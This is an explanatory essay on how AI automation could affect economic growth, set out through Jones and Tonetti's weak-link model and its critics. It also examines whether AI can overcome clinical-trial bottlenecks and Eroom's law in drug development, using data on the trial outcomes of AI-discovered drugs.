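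The published version of Charles Jones's essay gives a lower estimate. Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper also uses 0.2. The elasticity is uncertain, and this small change in it nearly halves the estimated gain, from 35% to 19%.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. Suppose AI did half of all human work at no cost, and the people it displaced moved to the remaining human tasks and became as productive as those already doing them. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about 48%, compared with 19% if they stayed idle. Many office workers would not make good electricians or nurses, at least not soon, so the actual gain is probably between these two figures.

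GDP is also a poor measure of some kinds of innovation. A medicine that gives people several more years of healthy life may add little to GDP. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that better health from AI-based research will matter more for well-being than any effect the research has on growth.

### Growth over the coming decades

These one-off gains don't include the effect of AI on research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for more research. This loop makes growth accelerate, while the remaining human tasks slow it down.

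If machines keep improving at the rate measured for private business, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the computer industry, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. If machines throughout the economy improve that fast, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, and the result means that growth speeds up so quickly that the equations stop describing a real economy.

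Neither set of dates is a firm forecast. The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run US average, so it describes an economy whose growth had already accelerated. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and in Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040.

The two scenarios differ so much because the loop can be either too weak or strong enough to sustain itself. Jones and Tonetti measure its strength with a number that is approximately

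$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_H + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and $g_Y$ is the initial growth of total output, 3% a year including population growth. They set $g_H$, the rate at which people improve, at 0.5%. If human tasks dwindle towards zero without ever quite disappearing, growth explodes when $\Phi$ is above one. The full calculation gives 0.95 for the slow scenario and 2.06 for the fast one.

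The slow scenario is therefore close to the threshold. Automation at 2% instead of 1.7% would raise the approximate value of $\Phi$ to about 1.1, a change well within the possible error in ChatGPT's estimates. Even then, growth would take centuries to explode, according to another of Jones and Tonetti's rough formulas. For anyone alive today, the speed of automation matters much more than whether $\Phi$ is slightly above or below one.

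### Why the last few per cent of tasks matter so much

Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for 95% of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises 3.6 times. It rises 7.2 times at 99% and about 19 times at 99.9%, and at 100% there is no limit. Automating the first third of the economy adds only 19%, while most of the possible gain comes from tasks that initially make up a tiny share of the economy.

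The economy's long-run growth rate also depends on the last tasks left to people. If people always have to do some essential work, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at it, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work people might still do decades from now include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines can do everything, they can also build more machines, and output no longer depends on the number of people.

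Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which humans always do 3% of tasks, one in which machines do every task by some date, and one in between. In the slow scenario, all three look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell which one we are in from growth statistics over the next few decades.

A task can also be very hard to automate without being impossible. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which a physical task takes ten million times as much computing power to automate as a cognitive one. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92. The inputs are rough, and computing power is unlikely to be the only thing robots lack. Still, the example shows that exponential growth can reduce a huge difference in difficulty to a delay of 80 years. Bara finds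 that people keep a permanent share of income only if the computing power needed for automation is infinite or its supply stops growing.

### Which assumptions the critics dispute

In a July 2026 reply, Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but disputes the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour.

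The prediction about speed rests on benchmarks in which AI rapidly matches people at cognitive work, and on the claim that the same will happen with physical work. The second claim matters most, because many of the tasks Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human are physical. The point about elasticity is only partly right. If energy is essential, a low elasticity makes an energy shortage just as damaging as a shortage of workers. The difference is that machines can build power stations but cannot quickly produce more trained adults.

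Bayesian Investor attributes roughly all of its disagreement with Jones to different views about when robots will reach human level. Timing seems to matter less among experts generally. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of when they expect it to arrive.

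Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements pay most. The Baumol effect strengthens this incentive, since spending shifts towards tasks that are slow to improve. But companies may be unable to automate these tasks however strong the incentive, and they already had good reasons to automate nursing or building work if they could.

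A model with a single stock of ideas also cannot represent AI research that specifically speeds up further AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. For instance, better software could help engineers design better chips, which would then run better software. Higher output also pays for more research, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. New ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against both feedback loops. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than this tendency.

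In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on complete automation of software research, and whether bottlenecks remain in that research is a separate question. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks elsewhere do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti may not disagree, since growth also explodes in their own fast scenario. The models differ on how much automation an explosion requires and how soon, and neither can establish how fast AI will take over tasks.

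Coey also objects that, within a task, Jones and Tonetti's model lets machines replace people but not help them, so AI never makes a nurse better at nursing. Bottleneck tasks would improve faster if people and AI did them together than if people did them alone. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This would relieve the shortage of human labour, though mainly in work that software can do. Finally, AI might change parameters that the model treats as fixed, for example by helping scientists build on earlier work. Coey admits that suggesting these extensions is much easier than modelling them, and he offers no growth forecast of his own.

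### Why harm could arrive before the benefits

If every task is essential, the harm from losing one can far exceed the gain from improving it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Charles Jones concludes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Large benefits require progress on almost every link, while an attacker only has to break one. His examples are criminals who use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

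Jones and Tonetti's equation shows how lopsided this can be. At an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good software raises GDP by 0.9%. If an attack instead destroyed 90% of what software does and nothing could replace it, GDP would fall to

$$\left(0.98 + 0.02 \times 10^{7/3}\right)^{-3/7} \approx 0.49$$

of its former level, a loss of about half from tasks that account for 2% of the economy. The exact figure means little, because nobody has estimated the elasticity under such extreme conditions and people would find ways to do some of the work by hand. Nor does the calculation tell us how likely an attack is to succeed, since defenders can use AI too. The damage would also depend on how many links have a spare. Hospitals keep backup generators, and banks keep copies of their records in more than one place.

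## What happened when single stages of innovation sped up in the past?

Drug research allows a historical test of these arguments. Several of its early steps became hundreds or thousands of times more productive long before modern AI, yet the research cost per new drug rose about a hundredfold in sixty years. If those steps had been the bottleneck, new drugs should have become much cheaper to develop.

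### Faster laboratories and more expensive drugs

To find a drug, chemists make compounds and test whether they act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Combinatorial chemistry, which assembles many compounds at once from building blocks, increased the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening, in which robots test whole libraries of compounds, became about ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers identify new targets, became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites these figures and tries to explain why drugs did not become cheaper as a result.

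Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards. Moore's law describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending kept growing.

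Approvals are a crude measure of output because they count a drug with a marginal benefit the same as a COVID vaccine, and because an approval meant something different in the 1960s. But financial measures show the same trend. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, and today it spends more on research than it makes in profit.

Amdahl's law can explain why faster laboratories did so little to reduce the cost of developing a drug. It cannot explain why that cost rose a hundredfold. Speeding up one stage should never make the whole process slower or more expensive, so something else must have got worse.

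### A growing pipeline since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell describes a modest improvement in approvals per dollar. Many of the additional drugs treat rare diseases, though, so they have fewer eligible patients. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an article in a biotechnology investor's newsletter, The Century of Biology, says the decline has continued. Both accounts could be right if approvals per dollar improved after 2010 and then fell again as spending kept growing and approvals levelled off at about 50 a year.

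The number of drug candidates has about doubled over the past decade while approvals have stayed near 50 a year, which Formation Bio, in *Uneven Frontiers* (2026), takes as proof that trials are the main bottleneck. (Formation Bio develops drugs, so it gains if investors agree.) Lloyd (2026), in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, gives the data company Citeline's totals for drugs in development worldwide. The approvals below come from SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* and FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*.

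| Year | Drugs in development worldwide | Novel drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,582 | 50 |
| 2022 | 20,109 | 37 |
| 2023 | 21,292 | 55 |
| 2024 | 22,825 | 50 |
| 2025 | 23,875 | 46 |

The growth in the table is partly an artefact of Citeline pausing its usual removal of inactive drugs, which inflated the 2025 count. After the company cleared much of the backlog, the total for January 2026 was 22,940. Lloyd thinks the true number has been fairly flat for a few years.

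The contrast also depends on the starting year. In 2010 the pipeline held 9,737 drugs and the FDA approved 20 to 30 a year, so both figures have roughly doubled since. Most drugs approved today entered the pipeline when it was much smaller, and many of the candidates added since have not had time to succeed or fail. The count from the FDA's main drug centre also leaves out vaccines and gene therapies. OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025* puts the 2025 total at 58 when the agency's biologics centre is included. Lloyd expects 2025 to have been the best year ever for first launches worldwide.

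The number of drugs in each trial phase is better evidence that testing is slow. Citeline counts 4,061 drugs in Phase 1 and 3,913 in Phase 2, even though many drugs fail between the two. Lloyd argues that Phase 2 takes much longer, so drugs accumulate there, as Little's law would predict.

### The genome forecast of 2001

In 2001, the year scientists published the first drafts of the human genome, the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey predicted that genomics would make drug development harder for several years, because it would give companies many new targets whose role in disease nobody understood well. Joe Dougherty, a Lehman analyst, told Osborne, an editor at the trade publication BioWorld, to expect more failures in Phase 2, "where you find out that you didn't quite understand the biology". Costs were expected to rise, and conditions were expected to improve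 in 2005.

The Boston Consulting Group was more hopeful. It estimated that genetics could, in the best case, save more than \$500 million and up to two years per drug, according to Drug Discovery Online's *Potential for high risks, huge rewards in drug research and development* (2001). Those savings would have more than halved the cost of bringing a drug to market.

Lehman and McKinsey were right about the direction of costs but too optimistic about the recovery, since approvals per dollar kept falling until about 2010. They also identified a way a faster stage can do harm, which Amdahl's law leaves out. Suppose a Phase 2 trial costs \$30 million and one drug in three passes, so each success costs \$90 million. If companies start testing drugs against poorly understood targets and only one in five passes, each success costs \$150 million, even though the trials are no more expensive. A company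 can avoid this by testing only drugs aimed at its best targets, but in 2001 it had no reliable way to tell which targets those were.

### Calculations in economics, physics and biology

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Jones lists the steps an economist has to take to use confidential US census data: choose a question, apply for approval, get access to a secure data centre, learn how the files are organised, write and run the analysis, and go through a disclosure review before taking any results out. Faster computers have made the calculations almost instantaneous, but they don't speed up the approval or the review.

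In particle physics, theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. Computers became more than a million times faster in between, but physicists still had to wait for a powerful enough collider. Faster computers made this new kind of experiment possible, because nobody could have sorted through the collisions by hand, but they didn't make it quick to build.

It is too early to tell whether AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has affected drug approvals. Google DeepMind released the current approach in 2021, and a drug that chemists began designing with it then would normally still be in testing. Cavalli found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold, which shows how they reorganised their work but not whether patients will get medicines sooner.

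By 2012, before AlphaFold, working out a protein's structure with X-rays took at most a thousandth of the labour it had fifty years earlier, and databases held 300 times as many structures as they had 25 years before. Yet drug approvals per dollar fell throughout this period. AlphaFold may help more, since it can predict structures that X-ray methods could not resolve. But in Jones's example of a cancer drug, researchers must also learn how cells chemically modify the protein, find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people.

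### Why did drugs become so expensive?

Trials are one likely cause. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which all research before human trials accounts for only 7% of out-of-pocket development costs. Making that research free would therefore save only 7%, unless it also produced better drug candidates. Trials have also become more expensive. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, says that a trial cost \$10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost \$500,000. Inflation explains little of this increase, since US consumer prices rose less than threefold. The Baumol effect probably explains some of it, but nurses' and doctors' wages have not risen fiftyfold, so trials must also involve more work per patient or more expensive procedures. If trials are the main cause, AI will make drugs much cheaper only by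 changing trials or reducing the number that fail.

Another possibility is that ideas are getting harder to find because earlier researchers made the easy discoveries. If so, AI could compensate by supplying more research effort, but it would have to supply ever more just to keep progress steady. Scannell and Bosley object that this explanation risks being circular, because people infer that the remaining discoveries are hard from the decline in research productivity, then use that difficulty to explain the decline. Scannell adds that chemists have almost unlimited compounds left to try and that many plausible targets remain unexploited.

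Existing drugs also make new ones harder to sell, which Scannell and his colleagues call the "better than the Beatles" problem. When a patent expires, competitors sell the same drug for perhaps a tenth of the price. These generic drugs accounted for about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and account for over 90% today. A new antidepressant has to be better than cheap drugs that already work for many patients, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where researchers have had little success. On this account, medicine's past successes explain part of the decline. AI could not lower the standard for new drugs, and any excellent drug it helped to create would eventually raise it.

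### Screening more candidates or predicting better

Scannell's preferred explanation is that laboratory tests have become worse at predicting which drugs will work in people. Scannell and Bosley measure this predictive validity as the correlation between drug candidates' laboratory scores and their eventual results in patients. A correlation of 1 would mean that the laboratory ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 would mean that its ranking is useless.

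In their model, a laboratory screens many candidates and sends only the highest scorers to human trials. Both the score and the result are normally distributed. If 1% of all candidates would work in people, the model gives the following shares of successes among those sent to trials.

| Correlation with results in people | Best 1 in 1,000 goes to trials | Best 1 in 10,000 goes to trials |
|---|---|---|
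| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

With a correlation of 0.4, choosing the best candidate in a thousand gives a success rate of 14%. Screening ten times as many candidates raises the rate to 21%, while improving the correlation by 0.1 instead raises it to 23%. The table also shows how the gain from a large technical advance could be lost. A company that screened ten times as many candidates, but moved from a disease where the correlation was 0.5 to one where it was 0.4, would see its success rate fall from 23% to 21%.

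Scannell and Bosley suspect that something like this happened across the industry. Animal tests of treatments for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to good drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to keep using the tests. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. The laboratory models for these diseases are poor, and they remain in use because nobody has found a drug good enough to make them redundant.

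This explanation fits with the rising standard set by generics, which pushed companies towards harder diseases, and with drug candidates failing in trials more often than in the 1970s. But nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, because that would require testing many candidates in people, including those that did badly in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley show that a small decline in validity could have cancelled out enormous gains in screening, but they don't show that this happened.

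If they are right, AI will achieve little by only generating more candidates, but could achieve a great deal by predicting human results slightly better. However, AI trained on poor laboratory models may reproduce their errors. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second test can even lower the success rate if its results mostly match those of the first and are a poor guide to results in patients. For this reason, Scannell expects AI to have a modest effect on drug discovery in the near term, though he wrote before the current generation of AI models.

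Companies also have weak incentives to develop better disease models. They can patent a new molecule, but once a trial proves that a better model identified the right biological mechanism, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model. In 2018, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on results from laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

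### How sequencing eventually paid off

Cheap DNA sequencing transformed one part of medicine by letting researchers identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and build or choose laboratory models with the same fault. These models predict human results relatively well. Scannell and Bosley, and Scannell in a later essay, credit them with much of the increase in approvals since about 2010. The Century of Biology reports that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when genetic data support their mechanism. At that rate, a company needs a third to a half as many trials for each success, even if every trial takes as long as before.

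The same technology disappointed investors while it mainly supplied more targets, and began to produce gains once it helped researchers choose the right targets and patients. That happened about a decade after the first drafts of the genome, and the gains have been uneven. Genetics has been much less useful for building good models of common diseases, where single genes matter less.

For AI to do for Alzheimer's what sequencing did for some rare diseases, it would have to predict whether a drug will help patients. Formation Bio expects this kind of prediction to improve last, after molecular design and toxicity, because it would require detailed records of how millions of people respond to many drugs. Most of those records do not exist yet, and collecting them requires the same slow trials that better predictions are supposed to replace.

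## Are clinical trials the binding stage for medicines found with AI?

Clinical trials take up most of the time between the first animal tests of a medicine and its approval, and most candidates fail in them. AI that only finds molecules faster therefore leaves most of that time unchanged. AI could help more by raising the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, where researchers first look for evidence of benefit. AI-discovered drugs seem to have passed Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, but so few have finished it that even a large improvement could have gone undetected.

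### How long each stage takes and how many drugs pass

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates averages for 2000 to 2018 from FDA records, a public trial registry and databases of trial contracts. The costs below are for taking one drug through each stage once.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Share of drugs that pass | Cost per drug |
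|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical (laboratory and animal tests) | 31.2 | 68.0% | \$11.8 million |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 60.2% | \$7.1 million |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 35.9% | \$21.0 million |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 65.5% | \$89.3 million |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 88.3% | \$2.6 million |

The whole sequence takes 117 months, or nearly ten years, and the three trial phases account for 60% of it. If preclinical work became instantaneous, trials and review would still take 7.2 years, so the whole sequence would be 1.36 times as fast. This estimate is generous because preclinical work includes animal tests, which AI cannot make instantaneous just by designing molecules faster.

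On the other hand, the 31 months may leave out much of the search for a target and a molecule. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the typical time from identifying a target to choosing a candidate at three to five years. Adding four years at the start brings the total to 13.8 years. Instant discovery would then make the process 1.41 times as fast, and making preclinical work instant too would make it 1.92 times as fast. The four years probably overlap somewhat with the 31 months, so the true gains would be smaller.

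Other estimates of trial times are longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval for 2011 to 2020. With that figure, making preclinical work instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.25. Part of the difference is that Sertkaya and colleagues measure from the start of one phase to the start of the next, and phases often overlap. If each phase had to finish before the next began, their figures for trials and review would add up to 9.7 years.

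The averages also vary widely between diseases. In Phase 2, 27% of cancer drugs pass, compared with 57% of drugs for blood disorders. Cancer drugs spend more than eight years in trials and review, while drugs for infections spend about six.

AI could reduce costs by more than these durations suggest. Preclinical work makes up 7% of out-of-pocket costs when only successful drugs are counted. Companies start preclinical work on about twelve candidates for every approval, and including the failures raises the share to 27%. Investors also wait longest to recover this money because preclinical work comes first. When Sertkaya and colleagues include the return investors could have earned elsewhere, the average cost of a new drug is \$879 million, of which preclinical work makes up 40%. Making this work free could therefore save far more than 7%, though the estimate is rough because they derived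 preclinical costs from a ratio in an older study.

### Twice as many candidates, the same number of trials

Suppose 400 drugs enter Phase 1 each year. At these success rates, 241 go on to Phase 2, 86 to Phase 3 and 57 to the FDA, which approves 50. This is close to the actual number of yearly approvals in recent years.

If AI doubled the supply to 800 candidates a year but hospitals could run only as many trials as before, the FDA would still approve 50 drugs, unless companies got better at choosing which 400 to test. Doubling Phase 1 capacity alone would not help, because 482 drugs would then be ready for 241 places in Phase 2. Approvals would double to 100 only if every trial phase and the FDA could handle twice as many drugs.

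More candidates can still help if companies get better at choosing among them. How much this is worth depends on which failures they avoid.

### Why Phase 2 failures are the most expensive

In August 2026, Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Jack Scannell, who coined the term Eroom's law, published an assessment of AI in drug research in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across the stages of drug development. Higher clinical success rates, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference, according to co-author David Shaywitz in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Much AI work instead goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, which Shaywitz attributes to the plentiful labelled data in that area.

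Szalay, writing for the OECD, describes an earlier calculation that Bender published with Isidro Cortés-Ciriano in 2021. In that calculation, cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the total cost of a project. The table applies a similar calculation to the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues. It shows how much the cost per approved drug falls if a single stage improves by 20%, excluding the cost of capital and of studies after approval.

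| Stage improved | 20% cheaper | 20% fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Phase 1 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Phase 2 | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Phase 3 | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| FDA review | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Reducing Phase 2 failures saves almost twice as much as any other change in the table. About 64% of drugs fail at this stage, so avoiding 20% of those failures raises the pass rate from 36% to 49%. Each extra success spreads the cost of all the earlier work over more medicines. Phase 3 is much more expensive, but most drugs that reach it pass, so there are fewer failures to avoid. With 20% fewer failures at every stage, the cost per approval falls by about a third, compared with half in the 2021 calculation.

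In the example with 400 drugs a year, 20% fewer Phase 2 failures would raise approvals from 50 to 68. But 117 drugs instead of 86 would then need Phase 3 trials, which need far more patients than earlier trials. Dividing each stage's cost by its cost per patient gives about 90 patients per drug in Phase 1, 360 in Phase 2 and 1,700 in Phase 3. If the total number of trial patients could not grow, companies would have to start fewer drugs, and approvals would rise only to about 57. So if more drugs passed Phase 2, Phase 3 could become the binding stage for the number of drugs approved.

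### The success rate of AI-discovered drugs

The most widely cited count comes from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their analysis, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase 1 (87.5%) and four of ten succeeded in Phase 2.

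Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies absorb and remove it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients, which *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes as a test of the underlying biology. AI may therefore have become good at designing molecules that people tolerate and absorb well, without getting better at choosing targets.

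If the Phase 1 pass rate of 87.5% held up, 350 of the 400 drugs in the example would go on to Phase 2 instead of 241. Approvals would rise from 50 to 73, but this would take 45% more Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. If Phase 2 had no spare capacity, approvals would stay at 50. A higher pass rate in Phase 2, by contrast, would produce more medicines from the same number of Phase 2 trials.

AI may also explain only part of the Phase 1 result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes involve established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would need conventional drugs aimed at equally familiar targets.

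The Phase 2 result is weak evidence in either direction. Four successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the true success rate, so the count would not be surprising if AI had doubled the historical rate of 36% or made it much worse. The historical average may also be the wrong benchmark. About half of the studies of AI-discovered drugs are in cancer, where only 27% of drugs normally pass Phase 2, so 40% might be a modest improvement. It is reasonable to conclude that nobody has shown AI to improve Phase 2 results, but the evidence does not rule out an improvement.

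IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, describes an analysis of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Sixty of the drugs had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. These counts don't give a success rate, because a drug can complete a trial without having worked. The median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial, much longer than the months reported for designing some molecules.

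The count of eight completions in 2026 is also lower than the ten Phase 2 results that Jayatunga and colleagues had found by the end of 2023. The two counts must use different criteria, because "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning. Some companies use AI to choose the target and design the molecule, while others use it for one step of an otherwise conventional project, and no government registry records the difference.

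### Rentosertib, BEN-2293 and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the best example of a drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs, and it works by blocking a protein called TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own paper, reports that they went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months. This usually takes three to five years, so they saved 1.5 to 3.5 years.

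In the Phase 2a trial, an early and fairly small Phase 2 trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients also kept taking their standard medicines. Rare side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. According to the *Nature Medicine* paper on the trial, forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

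A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to patients. That is promising for a drug whose target, according to one of the lead investigators, nobody had linked to fibrosis before. But each group had only about 18 patients, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that a Phase 3 trial treated its first patient in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, so Phase 3 alone will take about twice as long as the AI-assisted discovery did.

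In May 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, despite an early sign of benefit. In a Phase 2 trial, lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, attributes the decision partly to limited efficacy.

BEN-2293, BenevolentAI's skin treatment for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, failed more clearly. The company tested it in 91 adults for 28 days. The drug met the trial's main goal, which was safety, but missed its goals for reducing itch and inflammation. After the results came out in April 2023, the company laid off about 180 people. One would expect this pattern if AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing biological targets, though many conventional drugs fail in the same way.

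A drug discovered quickly can still fail. The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took less than a year of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years. Its developers abandoned it two years after the trials began.

As of November 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda now owns. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

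Whether zasocitinib would be the first approved AI drug depends on the definition. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but TYK2, the protein that the drug blocks, was already a known target. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, would not call it the first, since Nimbus had already found the compound in 2020. Approval would show that computational design can produce an excellent molecule. It would be little evidence that AI can find new targets, and an improvement in Phase 2 would probably have to come from finding them.

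An approval in early 2027 would come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, compared with an average of nearly ten from the start of preclinical work. AI should not get credit for the whole difference, because doctors can see within weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared, so psoriasis is unusually quick to study.

### Crowding around familiar targets

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who invests in young biotechnology companies, believes AI will be valuable to them in the long term, but he argued in October 2026 that it will lower the industry's productivity before raising it. In Pearlman's summary of the argument, AI lets small teams do design work that once required a large company, but the models learn from known targets and known chemistry and predict poorly outside them. New candidates are therefore concentrated on targets that already have many. Booth counts more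 than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programmes each.

These programmes compete for the same limited resources. Before a drug can enter trials, specialist laboratories have to check it for toxic effects, and manufacturers have to work out how to produce it reliably. The trials then need patients who have the right disease and are not already in another study. At the average rates above, 100 programmes would need a total of more than 65,000 patients over the three phases. Many of the resulting drugs would be little better than existing treatments. Booth expects the problem to get worse for three to five years before it improves.

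Crowding also makes success rates harder to interpret. If a hundred companies pursue a target that turns out not to matter to the disease, their drugs will tend to fail together. If the target is already well established, many of the drugs may pass Phase 2, but the tenth success helps patients much less than the first. A higher success rate could therefore come from companies copying each other more rather than from a better understanding of disease.

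Pearlman thinks crowding is as old as the modern drug industry, so AI can't be blamed for all of it. Booth accepts that patients may benefit if the best of many similar drugs wins, and objects mainly to the effect on investment returns, which can fall even while treatments improve. But investors who lose money on near-identical drugs may have less to spend on trials of new ideas.

### Could AI raise the Phase 2 success rate?

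The optimistic case is that many Phase 2 failures come from choosing the wrong target, and AI can help choose better ones. Genetic evidence for a target already makes success two to three times as likely, and AI could combine it with more data on tissues, cells and patients than a person could read. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a Boston Consulting Group article, Jayanth argues that there is reason to expect further gains in Phase 2 and Phase 3 because companies and universities are investing in this kind of work. Rentosertib is an early sign that the approach can work for an unfamiliar target. Even a modest improvement would help, since avoiding one in five Phase 2 failures would produce 36% more successes.

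The existing record also reflects older technology, since Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials up to 2023 and the drugs in them came from AI systems much weaker than today's. A drug that enters preclinical testing at the end of 2026 and moves at average speed would finish Phase 2 in 2033. For several years, then, trial results will offer little evidence against the view that current models are much better at biology than their predecessors.

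The main reason for doubt is the data. Shaywitz argues that AI does best when it has enough relevant observations, a clear objective and feedback that is fast, cheap and reliable. Protein structure prediction met these conditions unusually well, but predicting whether a drug will help a patient does not, because an experiment's result can depend on the cell type, the dose and even the laboratory. In *a conversation with jack scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell points out that around 90% of projects fail in people, although nearly all presumably worked in the animals and cells that researchers tested first. AI trained on those experiments may reproduce their errors.

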